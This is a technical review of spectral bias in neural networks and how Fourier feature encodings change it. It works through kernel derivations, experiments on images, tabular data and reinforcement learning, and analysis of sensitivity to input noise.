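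Over 80,000 training steps, the network learned the slow waves before the fast ones, on average over ten runs with different phases. The order was the same when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The fastest wave then contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the slowest, so a method that removed the largest error first would have started with the fast waves. The network was trained with Adam on all 200 points at every step, so the bias is not limited to plain gradient descent, and random sampling of examples cannot have caused it.

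The norms of the weight matrices grew as the network learned higher frequencies, which is consistent with the limit on its slope. Rahaman and colleagues also fitted networks with capped weights to a single spike, which contains all frequencies in equal amounts. Networks with a low cap never learned the high frequencies. Adding layers helped networks learn them much more than adding width did. A cap on the weights also limits how much an input error can change the output, so in this experiment the same cap that would protect against input noise also prevented the networks from learning fine detail.

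To test the effect of weight noise, Rahaman and colleagues trained the network on waves with frequencies from 10 to 50, moved its weights a set distance in a random direction, and measured the strength of each wave again, averaging over 100 directions. The fast waves lost much more of their strength than the slow ones, which suggests that a network needs finely matched weights to produce fast oscillations.

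This test would miss the effect of an input error, even though such an error is equivalent to a change in the weights. If the first layer computes $Wx+b$, adding $\delta$ to the input is equivalent to adding $W\delta$ to the offsets $b$. Adding the same $\delta$ to every input shifts the whole function sideways without changing the strength of any wave. The output at a given point can still change a lot, most of all where the function is steep.

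### Waves added to the labels

Nobody can compute the full spectrum of a function of 784 pixels, so for handwritten digits Rahaman and colleagues used an indirect test. They took images from two classes, labelled them 0 and 1, and added a wave to the labels:

$$\tau_k(x)=\tau_0(x)+\beta\sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the true label, $\beta$ is the amplitude of the noise, and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the image treated as a vector of pixel brightnesses. They trained the same kind of network on the noisy labels and measured its error on other images with clean labels.

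Larger amplitudes of low-frequency noise gave worse results throughout training. With high-frequency noise, the error on clean labels fell early in training and then rose again as the network fitted the noise. The lowest error barely depended on the noise amplitude. Stopping training at the lowest error would have given a network that had learned the digits and almost none of the noise.

Rahaman and colleagues confirmed the reason for the dip with a second version of the test. They replaced the waves with the eigenfunctions of a similarity measure between images, which behave like waves of increasing frequency, and made the noise strongest in the highest-frequency ones. The network's spectrum matched that of the clean labels after about 200 steps, when its error on those labels was also lowest.

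This is good evidence that early stopping protects against high-frequency target noise, but the conditions were favourable. The noise and the signal had different frequencies, whereas random labelling mistakes contain all frequencies equally, including those of the signal. Finding the best moment to stop also required clean labels, which people with noisy data may not have. "High frequency" is also relative here. At $k=0.5$, one of the higher frequencies in the test, the wave completes a cycle every 12.6 units of image length, and no image of this format is longer than 28, so the wave completes just over two cycles at most.

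A network whose training stops before it has learned a high-frequency wave should also be less sensitive to input noise than one that has learned it, but the experiment did not measure this.

### The shape of the data

Rahaman and colleagues tested how a winding curve weakens the bias by placing 1,000 points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, with radius $1+\frac12\sin(2\pi Lz)$ for $L$ petals. The target was a sum of ten waves along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200. The network had difficulty learning the high-frequency waves on a plain circle, but learned them more easily as the number of petals grew. The same happened when the network classified points by whether a single wave was above or below a threshold.

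The petals make the curve much longer. A circle of radius 1 has a circumference of about 6.3, so a wave of frequency 200 completes a cycle every 0.03 units. With 20 petals, the curve is more than 40 units long, and each cycle of the same wave covers over 0.2 units.

The gentler function that fits the longer curve should be less sensitive to input noise, but only if the noise moves points along the curve. With 20 petals, neighbouring strands are about 0.16 apart where they cross the unit circle. A sideways error of that size can put a point on another strand, where the correct output may be entirely different. A smaller error leaves the point between strands, where there are no training data. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks on this flower, changing only the starting weights. Both networks classified the points on the curve almost perfectly but disagreed widely elsewhere.

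Shape had a similar effect in an experiment with more realistic inputs. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, turned lists of 64 numbers into digit images. A second network learned random labels for these images faster than for points in a flat 64-dimensional region.

### Measuring frequency in image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended these tests to modern image classifiers, first adapting the label-noise method to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They mixed each correct training label with a uniform distribution over all classes, in proportions that followed a wave over the space of images. When a classifier starts to learn the wave, its loss on new images with wavy labels falls below its loss on the same images with clean labels. The gap measures how much of the wave it has learned.

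All six classifiers in the study showed spectral bias, learning the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately and never learning the highest-frequency ones during 250 passes through the training data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily, and a stronger penalty on large weights delayed the learning of high frequencies.

This method changes the labels and requires a new training run for every wave. To study classifiers trained on ordinary labels, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also measured how the output changes along a straight line between two test images:

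$$X_\lambda=(1-\lambda)X_0+\lambda X_1,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

They ran the classifier on 50 to 100 evenly spaced blends of the two images, took the Fourier transform of each class probability along the line, and calculated the share of the total strength above a cut-off frequency. For CIFAR-10, they used 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 pairs from each combination of two classes. As a check, they applied the method to artificial functions of known frequency, and the measured share rose with the frequency.

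As training went on, the high-frequency share rose on lines between classes and fell on lines within a class. The gap between the two shares was also wider in more accurate classifiers, whose test accuracies ranged from 89.4% to 95.8%. It widened with more training data, with better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and when a second network learned from the outputs of the first. Mixup, an augmentation method that trains on blends of two images, widened the gap at low strengths and narrowed it at high ones.

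During training, a classifier therefore becomes flatter among images of the same class while its output changes more abruptly at the boundaries between classes. This is more complicated than learning a slow function and adding fast detail later. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the gap between within-class and between-class frequencies also grew during training, but in some networks the within-class frequency rose too, only more slowly. The researchers suggest that this is because ImageNet classes are more varied, and one of the networks showed higher frequencies within the more varied classes.

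The split matters for input noise because noise usually moves an image only a short way. This hardly changes the class probabilities of an image in a flat region, however steep the function is at a distant boundary, but it can change the predicted class of an image near a boundary. A classifier can therefore have high frequencies overall and still give stable predictions for most images, which an average over all lines would hide.

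However, flatness along these lines does not guarantee resistance to noise. Each line joins two photographs, whereas random noise in a CIFAR-10 image points in an arbitrary direction in 3,072-dimensional space, almost at right angles to any such line. The method also measures the share of the variation that is fast, not the size of the variation, so the slope can be steep even when the share is low. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge that blends of two photographs often do not look like natural images, and leave tests of robust classifiers to future work. They also note that researchers disagree on whether a robust classifier should be smoother or more complex than an ordinary one.

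### Amplitude before phase

Networks also learn some properties of images before others for reasons that have little to do with frequency. An image is a sum of waves, and their phases carry most of what people recognise. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, combined the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph, and the result looked like a noisy picture of the bird.

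To find out whether a network uses amplitudes or phases, they trained a small network to tell cotton from lace in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They then tested it on new patches and on copies of those patches with the phases swapped between the classes. Early in training, the network did equally well on both sets, so it must have relied on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped copies than on the originals, which shows that it had begun to use the phases.

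The frequencies here are image frequencies, and Ricci and colleagues stress that their result concerns amplitude and phase at any frequency, unlike the bias that Rahaman and colleagues found. The two results are still related through the functions the network has to learn. In images whose statistics are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, which a function can detect by multiplying two pixel values. In Ricci and colleagues' mathematical model, the phase signal first appears in products of four pixel values. Learning the simpler function first matches the order in kernel theory, from low degree to high, though the analysis by Ricci and colleagues does not rely on a constant kernel.

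Phases alone are provably very hard to learn if all amplitudes are equal on average. For images with $N$ pixels, a single neuron trained on a fresh example at each step fails with far fewer than $N^3$ examples and succeeds with far more than $N^3\log^2N$. For a 16 by 16 pixel patch, $N^3$ is about 17 million. Real images are easier because their amplitudes fall roughly in proportion to $1/f$, where $f$ is the image frequency, so a few low-frequency patterns account for most of the variation.

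To test the effect of this imbalance, Ricci and colleagues set every amplitude in the texture patches to one, and the network took much longer to start learning. They then gave both classes the natural amplitudes of cotton, so the amplitudes could no longer help tell the classes apart. The network still learned much faster than with equal amplitudes. An 18-layer convolutional network showed the same pattern on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The researchers conjecture that strong shared patterns reduce the number of examples a neuron needs from about $N^3$ to little more than $N$, because the neuron finds the strong patterns first and then searches among them.

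What a network learns first therefore depends partly on which patterns are strong in its inputs. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that spectral bias in very deep networks favours the main patterns of variation in the data. If input features are concentrated around some frequency $\mu$, the network learns frequencies near $\mu$ before lower ones.

### Tables and irregular targets

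A preference for smooth functions usually does little harm with photographs. It does more harm with tables, in which each row is a record and each column a different kind of quantity, such as age or income. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared neural networks with decision-tree methods on 45 datasets. A decision tree splits the data at thresholds, so its output can jump from one value to another. The tree methods did better, even after about 400 rounds of tuning for each method and dataset.

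To see whether smoothness was part of the reason, Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training labels by averaging them over nearby rows, and left the test labels unchanged. A little smoothing clearly reduced the accuracy of the tree methods but hardly affected the networks. The trees had been using irregular detail that the networks had mostly failed to learn.

Beyazit, Kozaczuk and colleagues, in *An Inductive Bias for Tabular Deep Learning* (2023), measured that detail directly by calculating the Fourier transform of the labels over the data points. They found that many tabular datasets had more high-frequency content than common image datasets, then changed the inputs to reduce this content. One method replaces each value with its rank in the column, which spreads out values that were crowded together. The table compares columns rescaled from 0 to 1 with ranked columns on four of their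 datasets.

| Dataset | High-frequency content, rescaled | High-frequency content, ranked | Accuracy, rescaled | Accuracy, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE | 16.24 | 0.34 | 90.78% | 95.01% |
| Electricity | 1.46 | 0.18 | 85.28% | 86.10% |
| House | 1.31 | 0.11 | 88.94% | 89.61% |
| Bank marketing | 2.01 | 0.74 | 90.56% | 90.41% |

Lower frequencies generally went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 across eight datasets and three ways of preparing the inputs. The relation is loose, partly because ranking discards the distances between values. In artificial data where only the target's frequency changed, networks did worse as the frequency rose. Beyazit and colleagues also built a trainable layer that mixes scaling and ranking for each column. It improved the networks' results over 14 datasets but made no significant difference to a tree method, as expected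 if the benefit comes from reducing the effect of spectral bias.

Stretching the inputs does not make the system less sensitive to measurement errors. Multiplying an input column by 10 makes the target vary a tenth as fast in the new units, so it is easier to learn, but it also makes an error in the original measurement ten times as large. If the network learns the target equally well with and without the scaling, the same measurement error changes its output by the same amount. If it can learn the steep parts only after scaling, it becomes more sensitive. Replacing values with their ranks has a similar effect where values are crowded, because a small error can move a value past many others.

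How much smoothness helps depends on the task as well as the inputs. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the same image collections either to choose a class or to output the class number as a quantity. They also learned the activation function in an outer training loop. For choosing a class, the learned functions were hardly better than ReLU, and some closely resembled a smooth version of it. For predicting the number, they were clearly better, and the more accurate networks had outputs that rose and fell more between training images. Value functions in reinforcement learning also predict quantities, so good results with ReLU classifiers may not carry over to them.

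### Tests that changed the inputs

Few of these experiments involved anything like input noise. Grinsztajn and colleagues came close when they added columns of random numbers to their tables, which reduced the accuracy of simple networks more than that of tree methods. They attribute this to the way such networks treat all rotations of the data alike and so must discover which columns matter. But a network could in principle learn to ignore the random columns, because they were present during training. That would not protect it from a faulty reading in a column it needs.

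In one experiment, Rahaman and colleagues used adversarial images to study the shape of a classifier's decision regions, not its accuracy under noise. They took adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images that a 20-layer network misclassified and looked for paths from them to real images of the predicted class. They found a path for every pair they tried, and the predicted class stayed the same along each path. The paths were on average only 3% longer than a straight line.

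A function dominated by low frequencies should have few isolated pockets where its output differs from that of the surrounding area, and the connected regions are consistent with this. The altered images still fooled the classifier, however. An image can lie close to the edge of a large, simple region, so that a small step in the right direction crosses it. Random noise rarely points in exactly that direction, so this experiment doesn't show how well the classifier would handle noise from an imprecise camera.

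## Theory: what Fourier features change, and what that implies for noisy inputs

An ordinary ReLU network learns high frequencies slowly because its neural tangent kernel has small eigenvalues for them. Fourier features give the network a different kernel, whose width depends on the frequency scale. With a narrow kernel, the network can learn fine detail quickly, but it is also more sensitive to input noise because a small input error moves the features a long way.

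### Random waves and the kernel they approximate

Let $w$ be one of the $m$ weight vectors in a Fourier feature layer, with the factor $2\pi$ included, so that its length $|w|$ is in radians per unit of input. The inner product of its cosine and sine features at two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\cos(w\cdot x)\cos(w\cdot x')+\sin(w\cdot x)\sin(w\cdot x')=\cos\big(w\cdot(x-x')\big)$$

The result depends only on the difference $\Delta=x-x'$, so it is shift-invariant: moving both inputs by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The average over all $m$ vectors is a measure of similarity between inputs:

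$$h(\Delta)=\frac1m\sum_j\cos(w_j\cdot\Delta)$$

If the vectors come at random from a probability distribution, this average approaches the distribution's Fourier transform as $m$ grows. Rahimi and Recht used this in reverse, starting from a kernel they wanted to approximate. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous shift-invariant function is a valid kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. After scaling, that measure is a probability distribution, so every such kernel comes with a recipe for drawing frequencies. Weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\omega$ give the Gaussian kernel

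$$k(\Delta)=e^{-\omega^2|\Delta|^2/2}$$

The wider the spread of the weights, the narrower the kernel.

A finite number of waves gives only an estimate of the similarity between two inputs. For a fixed pair of inputs and $m$ weight vectors, Rahimi and Recht show that the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. With 1,000 weight vectors, the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is at most 1.3%. *On The Relative Error of Random Fourier Features for Preserving Kernel Distance* (2022) gives the variance contributed by a single weight vector, which is zero for identical inputs and approaches one half for distant ones. With 256 vectors, the estimate for two distant inputs whose similarity should be 0 will therefore typically be off by about 0.04.

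The sine-only layer of Yang and colleagues gives each sine a random shift $b$ instead of pairing it with a cosine. The product of $\sin(w\cdot x+b)$ and $\sin(w\cdot x'+b)$ averages to $\frac12\cos(w\cdot\Delta)$ over all shifts, but for any one shift it also depends on the inputs' positions. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) therefore bounds the error of the randomly shifted version without assuming shift invariance. *Feature maps for the Laplacian kernel and its generalizations* (2025) uses sine and cosine pairs because their approximation error is lower.

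### The composite kernel

Rahimi and Recht fitted a weighted sum of the features. Tancik and colleagues put a ReLU network on top, which has a neural tangent kernel of its own. Since $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$ for every pair, all feature vectors lie on a sphere, where the network's kernel is some function $h_{\text{NTK}}$ of the inner product of its two inputs. Here that inner product is the similarity $h$, up to a constant factor, and the composite kernel is

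$$K(x,x')=h_{\text{NTK}}\big(h(x-x')\big)$$

This kernel is shift-invariant too, unlike the kernel of a ReLU network on raw coordinates, which depends on how far the inputs are from the origin. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on a bell-shaped curve in different positions. The plain network learned the curve when its peak was at zero but learned it less well when the peak was elsewhere. When the input was first mapped to a single sine and cosine pair, the network learned the curve equally well in every position.

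For evenly spaced points on an interval that wraps around, the eigenvectors are waves, as on the circle, but their eigenvalues now depend on the features. The choice of features therefore determines how fast the network learns each frequency.

The network on top adds frequencies that the features lack. When we expand $h_{\text{NTK}}$ in powers of $h$, the higher powers contain sums and differences of the original frequencies. For example, features of frequency 1 and 10 produce 2, 9, 11 and 20 in the squared term. Tancik and colleagues say each frequency "spreads" over its neighbours, and they found that deeper networks spread frequencies further and needed fewer features to reproduce an image. This helps to explain why a few hundred random frequencies are enough, even though the size of a complete grid of frequencies would grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

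### How far a training point reaches

Li and Pathak derive an exact kernel for a simpler network, which outputs a weighted sum of Fourier features with no ReLU layers in between. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, the angle between two of them is $t$, and the entries of the weight matrix $B$ start with standard deviation $\sigma$. Training the output weights contributes the Gaussian kernel

$$e^{-\sigma^2|x-x'|^2/2}$$

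Training $B$ contributes the same expression multiplied by $x\cdot x'$, because the derivative of $b\cdot x$ with respect to the weights $b$ is $x$. On the sphere, $x\cdot x'=\cos t$ and $|x-x'|^2=2(1-\cos t)$, so the sum is

$$k(t)=(1+\cos t)\,e^{\sigma^2(\cos t-1)}$$

At $t=0$ the kernel equals 2 for every scale. The table compares this with its value for two inputs 30 degrees apart.

| Frequency scale $\sigma$ | Kernel at 30° | Share of its value at 0° |
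|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.86 | 93% |
| 1 | 1.63 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.0000028 | 0.00014% |

If a training step raises the output at one point by 1, it raises the output 30 degrees away by 0.93 at the smallest scale and by about a millionth at the largest.

The eigenvalues change just as much. On a circle, the formula implies that with $\sigma=10$, frequency 10 takes 1.6 times as long to learn as frequency 1. With $\sigma=1$, it takes about 400 million times as long, compared with 217 times for the ReLU network that Basri and colleagues analysed. Fourier features with a small scale can therefore make spectral bias much stronger. Li and Pathak use a small scale for this reason, since they think the eigenvalues of ReLU networks fall too slowly to filter out noise.

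The formula matched the kernels of ten randomly initialised networks with 1,024 features, but it overestimates the scale that deeper networks need to learn high frequencies. It gives very high frequencies large eigenvalues only at scales of 100 to 1,000, yet Tancik and colleagues reproduced fine image detail with scales between 1 and 10. Part of the gap arises because the formula leaves out the factor $2\pi$, so a scale of 10 in their layer corresponds to 63 in the formula. Li and Pathak attribute the gap to depth. When they computed the kernel numerically with three hidden ReLU layers after the Fourier features, larger scales still favoured high frequencies, but scales of 1 to 10 were enough.

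Molina and colleagues extend the analysis beyond evenly spaced inputs on a circle. For a very wide network with one layer of Fourier features, they derive a differential equation for the error at each frequency during training. A suitable distribution of initial weights can control or remove the spectral bias. Numerical solutions of the equation behaved much like trained networks, and the same principle held in experiments with more layers.

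### Underfitting and overfitting

Once a very wide network has finished training, its output is a sum of copies of the kernel, one centred on each training point:

$$f(x)=\sum_i c_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

If the kernel is much wider than the detail in the target, neighbouring copies of it overlap almost completely. The network can then reproduce the detail only with large coefficients $c_i$ of opposite sign that nearly cancel, and gradient descent takes a very long time to reach them. Training usually stops before that, so the result is too smooth.

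If the kernel is narrower than the gaps between training points, each copy of it affects little beyond its own point. The network fits the training data quickly and exactly, but in the gaps its output depends more on the shape of the kernel than on the target, and may oscillate even if the target does not.

Tancik and colleagues showed both failures with 32 training points from a function of one input. They gave the feature of frequency $j$ an amplitude of $1/j^p$, so a smaller $p$ strengthened the high frequencies. Each reduction in $p$ lowered the training error, but the error between the training points was lowest at $p=1$. They then replaced the full set of frequencies with 16 random ones, drawn from four types of distribution. The error depended on the standard deviation of the frequencies and hardly at all on the type of distribution. The best random sets did as well as a full set.

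The right scale therefore depends on how fine the detail is and how densely the data cover it. With a scale of 10, which worked best for photographs, the similarity $h$ falls to one half at a distance of 0.019, or about 10 pixels in an image 512 pixels wide. With a scale of 1, that distance is 96 pixels.

### Fixed or trained weights, and the raw input

Tancik and colleagues tried training the weights inside the sines and cosines and found no benefit, because the weights barely moved from their starting values. Their networks had two or three inputs and 256 frequencies, enough for randomly chosen weights to cover the useful directions. But in reinforcement learning, Li and Pathak found that fixing the weights slowed learning on all four tasks they tried, and the gap grew with the number of inputs. In a space with dozens of dimensions, the value function is unlikely to vary along a random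 direction.

The two-layer formula suggests another reason to train the weights when the scale is small. With fixed weights, the kernel is only the exponential factor, which is nearly 1 for every pair of inputs if $\sigma$ is 0.01. A network with this kernel quickly learns a constant but little else. Training the weights adds the $\cos t$ term, which lets the network learn linear dependence on the inputs.

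Fixed weights have an advantage when inputs are noisy because the layer's sensitivity stays at the level its designer chose. Trained weights can grow, as they did in Li and Pathak's agents.

Li and Pathak add the raw input to the features because each random wave mixes all the inputs, and later layers may take a long time to separate them. Without it, their agents could still learn tasks with few inputs but had much more trouble with a four-legged body and a humanoid. Yang and colleagues call the raw input "a crutch" and report that they could leave it out, even for the four-legged body, by using more than 40 features per input. Kernel theory can't be used to choose between these remedies, because the raw input makes no difference in an infinitely wide two-layer network.

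### The direction and spacing of the waves

Positional encoding, the version of Fourier features that graphics researchers first used, applies waves to each coordinate separately. Their frequencies are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. Because each wave depends on only one coordinate, $h$ is an average of one similarity per coordinate. Two points in a plane that share one coordinate therefore keep a similarity of about one half even when they are far apart in the other. As a result, a training point affects predictions unusually far away along the axes.

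Tancik and colleagues trained networks on images of plain waves running in 16 different directions. Positional encoding did well along the axes and worse in between, whereas Gaussian weights did about equally well in every direction. Li and Pathak found that weights that started on the axes with logarithmic spacing were consistently worse for reinforcement learning than Gaussian ones, even though the agents could adjust them and also received the raw input. The direction of the waves is a more likely cause than the spacing of the frequencies, which mattered little in the experiments with one input.

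Molina and colleagues mention using sines as the activation function in every layer as another way to weaken the bias. This makes the frequencies harder to control, because a sine of a sine contains new frequencies. For instance, $\sin(5\sin x)$ contains more of frequency 3 than of frequency 1, and a large amount of frequency 5. With sines in the first layer only, the frequency scale has a more direct meaning, although the ReLU layers still spread the frequencies.

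### Converting between scales

The scales $\sigma$ and $\beta$ in the reinforcement learning papers are not in the same units. Li and Pathak draw weights with standard deviation $\sigma$ and multiply by $2\pi$ inside the sine. The code of Yang and colleagues draws them with standard deviation $\beta/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and multiplies by $\pi$. The starting weights have the same spread when

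$$2\pi\sigma=\frac{\pi\beta}{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma=\frac{\beta}{2d}$$

| Design | Waves | Weights inside the waves | Raw input | Spread of each weight, with $2\pi$ or $\pi$ included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tancik and colleagues | Sine and cosine | Fixed | Left out | $2\pi\sigma$ |
| Li and Pathak | Sine and cosine | Trained | Added | $2\pi\sigma$ |
| Yang and colleagues | Sine with a shift | Trained | Left out | $\pi\beta/d$ |

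For Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, Yang and colleagues use $\beta=10$. The state has two numbers, position and speed, so this is equivalent to a $\sigma$ of 2.5. Li and Pathak use a $\sigma$ of 0.001 on some tasks, which for a robot with 30 inputs is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.06.

Dividing by $d$ also changes how the waves' frequency depends on the number of inputs. A weight vector with $d$ independent entries has a typical length of $\sqrt d$ times the spread of one entry. As inputs are added, the waves therefore oscillate faster if $\sigma$ is held constant, since $|w|\approx2\pi\sigma\sqrt d$, but more slowly if $\beta$ is held constant, since $|w|\approx\pi\beta/\sqrt d$.

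### What input noise does to a wave

Suppose that each input carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. The weighted sum $w\cdot x$ then shifts by a random amount $z$ with standard deviation $s|w|$. Writing $u=w\cdot x+b$ for the value without noise,

$$\sin(u+z)=\sin u\cos z+\cos u\sin z$$

Positive and negative shifts are equally likely, so $\sin z$ averages to zero. The average of $\cos z$ is $e^{-s^2|w|^2/2}$, by the same formula that produced the Gaussian kernel. The average of the noisy wave is therefore the original wave at reduced height:

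$$\mathbb E\,[\sin(u+z)]=e^{-s^2|w|^2/2}\,\sin u$$

The average does not show how much a single reading varies. For that, take the squared difference between the noisy and the clean wave and average it over the noise and over all positions along the wave. Each wave squared averages one half, and the product of the two averages $\frac12e^{-s^2|w|^2/2}$. The root-mean-square change is therefore

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12+\tfrac12-e^{-s^2|w|^2/2}}=\sqrt{1-e^{-s^2|w|^2/2}}$$

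With noise of $s=0.01$, the results for a slower and a faster wave are:

| Cycles per unit of input | $s\lvert w\rvert$ | Height of the average wave | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 95% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 3.14 | 0.7% | 1.0 |

Two points picked at random on a sine wave of amplitude 1 also have a root-mean-square difference of 1.0, so at 50 cycles per unit the noisy feature alone carries almost no information about the true input.

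For weak noise, the change is about $s|w|/\sqrt2$, so doubling the frequency doubles it. For strong noise, it levels off at 1. A raw input has no such limit, so a very wrong sensor reading can change it, and the output of a ReLU neuron that receives it, by an arbitrarily large amount. Fourier features are therefore more sensitive than raw inputs to small errors, but they limit the effect of very large ones because sines and cosines stay between −1 and 1.

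The similarity $h$ also gives the change in a whole layer of sine and cosine pairs $F$. For an input error $\varepsilon$,

$$|F(x+\varepsilon)-F(x)|^2=2m\,\big(1-h(\varepsilon)\big)$$

If an input error is large enough to bring the similarity close to zero, the features change as much as if the input had been replaced with an unrelated one. The width of $h$, which determines how far a training point's influence extends, is therefore also the size of input error that the layer tolerates.

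The number of noisy inputs also matters. With Gaussian weights of constant scale, every wave contains noise from all the inputs, so a wave over 30 inputs shifts about 5.5 times as much as a wave over one. In Yang and colleagues' convention, dividing by $d$ more than offsets this increase. In positional encoding, each wave contains noise from only one input.

### Encoding a region instead of a point

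Graphics researchers use the same average for a different purpose. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that takes a position in a scene and returns its colour and density. To draw a pixel, NeRF evaluates the network at points along a line from the camera, although a pixel really covers a cone that widens with distance. Barron, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Mip-NeRF*, cut the cone into slices and approximate each slice by a Gaussian with centre $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The network then receives the average of each wave over the slice:

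$$\sin(w\cdot\mu)\,e^{-\frac12w^{\top}\Sigma w}$$

This is called integrated positional encoding. If the spread is $s$ in every direction, the exponent becomes $-s^2|w|^2/2$, as in the noise calculation. Waves much longer than the slice keep nearly their full height, while much shorter waves shrink to nearly zero.

With ordinary positional encoding, NeRF overfits if the top frequency is too high, so users have to tune it. Barron and colleagues fixed it at 32,768 times the lowest frequency, because the averaging removes frequencies too high for the slice. On images at several resolutions, going back to ordinary positional encoding raised their combined error from 0.0114 to 0.0186. They also dropped the raw coordinates, which had made no meaningful difference. *Mip-NeWRF* (2025) uses the same damping factor in a network that predicts wireless channels.

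The same method could damp features that come from a noisy sensor if the size of the noise is known. The measured value would still be wrong, but at 50 cycles per unit and $s=0.01$ the feature would change by only 0.007 instead of 1.0. Later layers could in principle scale the feature up again, but gradient descent would be slow to do so because a feature's contribution to $h$ is proportional to its height squared, about 0.00005 here.

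Sensor errors can also be correlated, for example when a crooked mount shifts two readings together. Waves along the axes don't capture this, because their averages depend only on the variance of each coordinate. *Mip-NeRF 360* (2021) shows three Gaussians that tilt in different directions but have identical features, and adds waves in other directions to distinguish them. It is unclear how much this helps, since Barron and colleagues gave the network the correlations in another form in an earlier test and saw no gain in accuracy.

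### From sensitive features to sensitive outputs

The noise formulas describe the first layer, and later layers can cancel its sensitivity. The simplest way is to give a noisy feature little weight. A network can also combine features so that the noise largely cancels. Take waves of 50 and 51 cycles per unit:

$$\cos(102\pi z)\cos(100\pi z)+\sin(102\pi z)\sin(100\pi z)=\cos(2\pi z)$$

With $s=0.01$, noise scrambles each of the four features on the left almost completely. The combination changes by only 0.044, because the same input error shifts all four features together and the effects mostly cancel. A ReLU network cannot multiply exactly, but it can approximate this combination. Independent noise in each feature would not cancel, so tests that add noise directly to the features do not measure sensitivity to input noise.

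A small scale does not guarantee a smooth output either. At $\sigma=0.001$ and with inputs of ordinary size, the waves are so slow that each sine is almost a straight line, so noise makes up the same share of the feature as of the raw input. The steepness of the output then depends mainly on the weights of the ReLU layers. The spread of the weights inside the waves may also grow during training.

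Some sensitivity to small input changes is also necessary. Li and Pathak built a maze of 64 by 64 squares in which safe squares lie next to lava, so the true value function changes sharply from one square to the next. An ordinary network gave neighbouring squares similar values, even when trained directly on the true ones, and its value function could not guide an agent through narrow corridors. A network with learned Fourier features and $\sigma=3$ reproduced the true values exactly. If an agent's estimate of its position is off by one square, this network will sometimes return a very different value, but so would any correct value function.

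A network that is less sensitive to its input can still make larger errors when that input is noisy. Take the earlier example of a slow wave with a ripple, $f(z)=\sin(2\pi z)+0.2\sin(20\pi z)$. With input noise of $s=0.01$, a network that has learned $f$ perfectly has a root-mean-square error of 0.096. A network that has learned only the slow wave has an error of 0.148 because it always misses the ripple. Leaving out the ripple gives a lower error only when $s$ exceeds about 0.019, or 19% of the ripple's wavelength.

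A network can do better than either by learning the ripple at reduced height. If the inputs cover the interval evenly, the height that minimises the squared error is the true height multiplied by $e^{-s^2|w|^2/2}$, the same factor as in integrated positional encoding. For the ripple at $s=0.01$, this factor is 82%. The best function for noisy inputs is therefore a slightly blurred version of the target, and a network's steepness is a fault only where it exceeds that of the blurred version.

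A scale that is too large can produce such excess steepness because the narrow kernel may add oscillations between training points and lets the network fit target noise. Suppose training points are 0.01 apart and their targets have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors at neighbouring points then typically differ by about 0.14, so a network that fits them exactly has extra slopes of about 14, more than twice the steepest slope of $\sin(2\pi z)$. With a wider kernel, the network averages the errors over many points, which prevents most of this extra sensitivity to input noise.

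## Regression and classification experiments with Fourier features

Tancik and colleagues tested Fourier features on networks that map a position in a picture, scan or scene to the value there, such as a colour or density. The networks used ReLU activations and had four layers of 256 neurons, or eight layers for 3D shapes. Each network received the coordinates in one of four forms: unchanged, as one sine and cosine pair per coordinate, as a positional encoding, or as Gaussian random features. The last two forms used 256 frequencies.

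### Images, shapes and scans

In the image task, each picture had its own network, which was trained on a quarter of the picture's 512 by 512 pixels and tested on another quarter. The pictures came from two collections, one of photographs and one of random strings of coloured text on a white background. Sixteen pictures from each collection were used to choose the frequency scale, and another 16 from each were used to calculate the scores.

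The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. For values between 0 and 1, it equals $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error, so an extra 3 decibels means about half the squared error. For 3D shapes, the score is the overlap between the true and learned shapes, with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Raw coordinates | One wave per coordinate | Positional encoding | Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
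| Photographs | 19.32 | 21.71 | 24.95 | 25.57 |
| Text images | 18.40 | 20.48 | 27.57 | 30.47 |
| CT, artificial images | 16.75 | 23.31 | 26.89 | 28.33 |
| CT, brain images | 15.44 | 16.95 | 19.55 | 19.88 |
| MRI, brain volumes | 26.14 | 28.58 | 32.23 | 34.51 |
| View synthesis | 22.41 | 23.16 | 25.28 | 25.48 |
| 3D shapes (overlap) | 0.864 | 0.892 | 0.960 | 0.973 |

With Gaussian features, the typical pixel error on text images was about 3% of the brightness range, compared with 12% for raw coordinates. The choice between Gaussian features and positional encoding mattered less. Gaussian features led by 2.9 decibels on text images but by only 0.2 decibels in view synthesis, where the network learns a scene from photographs and renders it from new angles.

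The shape scores come from test points close to the surface. When the test points filled the whole box around the object, raw coordinates gave an overlap of 0.959, and Gaussian features raised it only to 0.988. Gaussian features therefore helped mostly with the fine detail of the surface.

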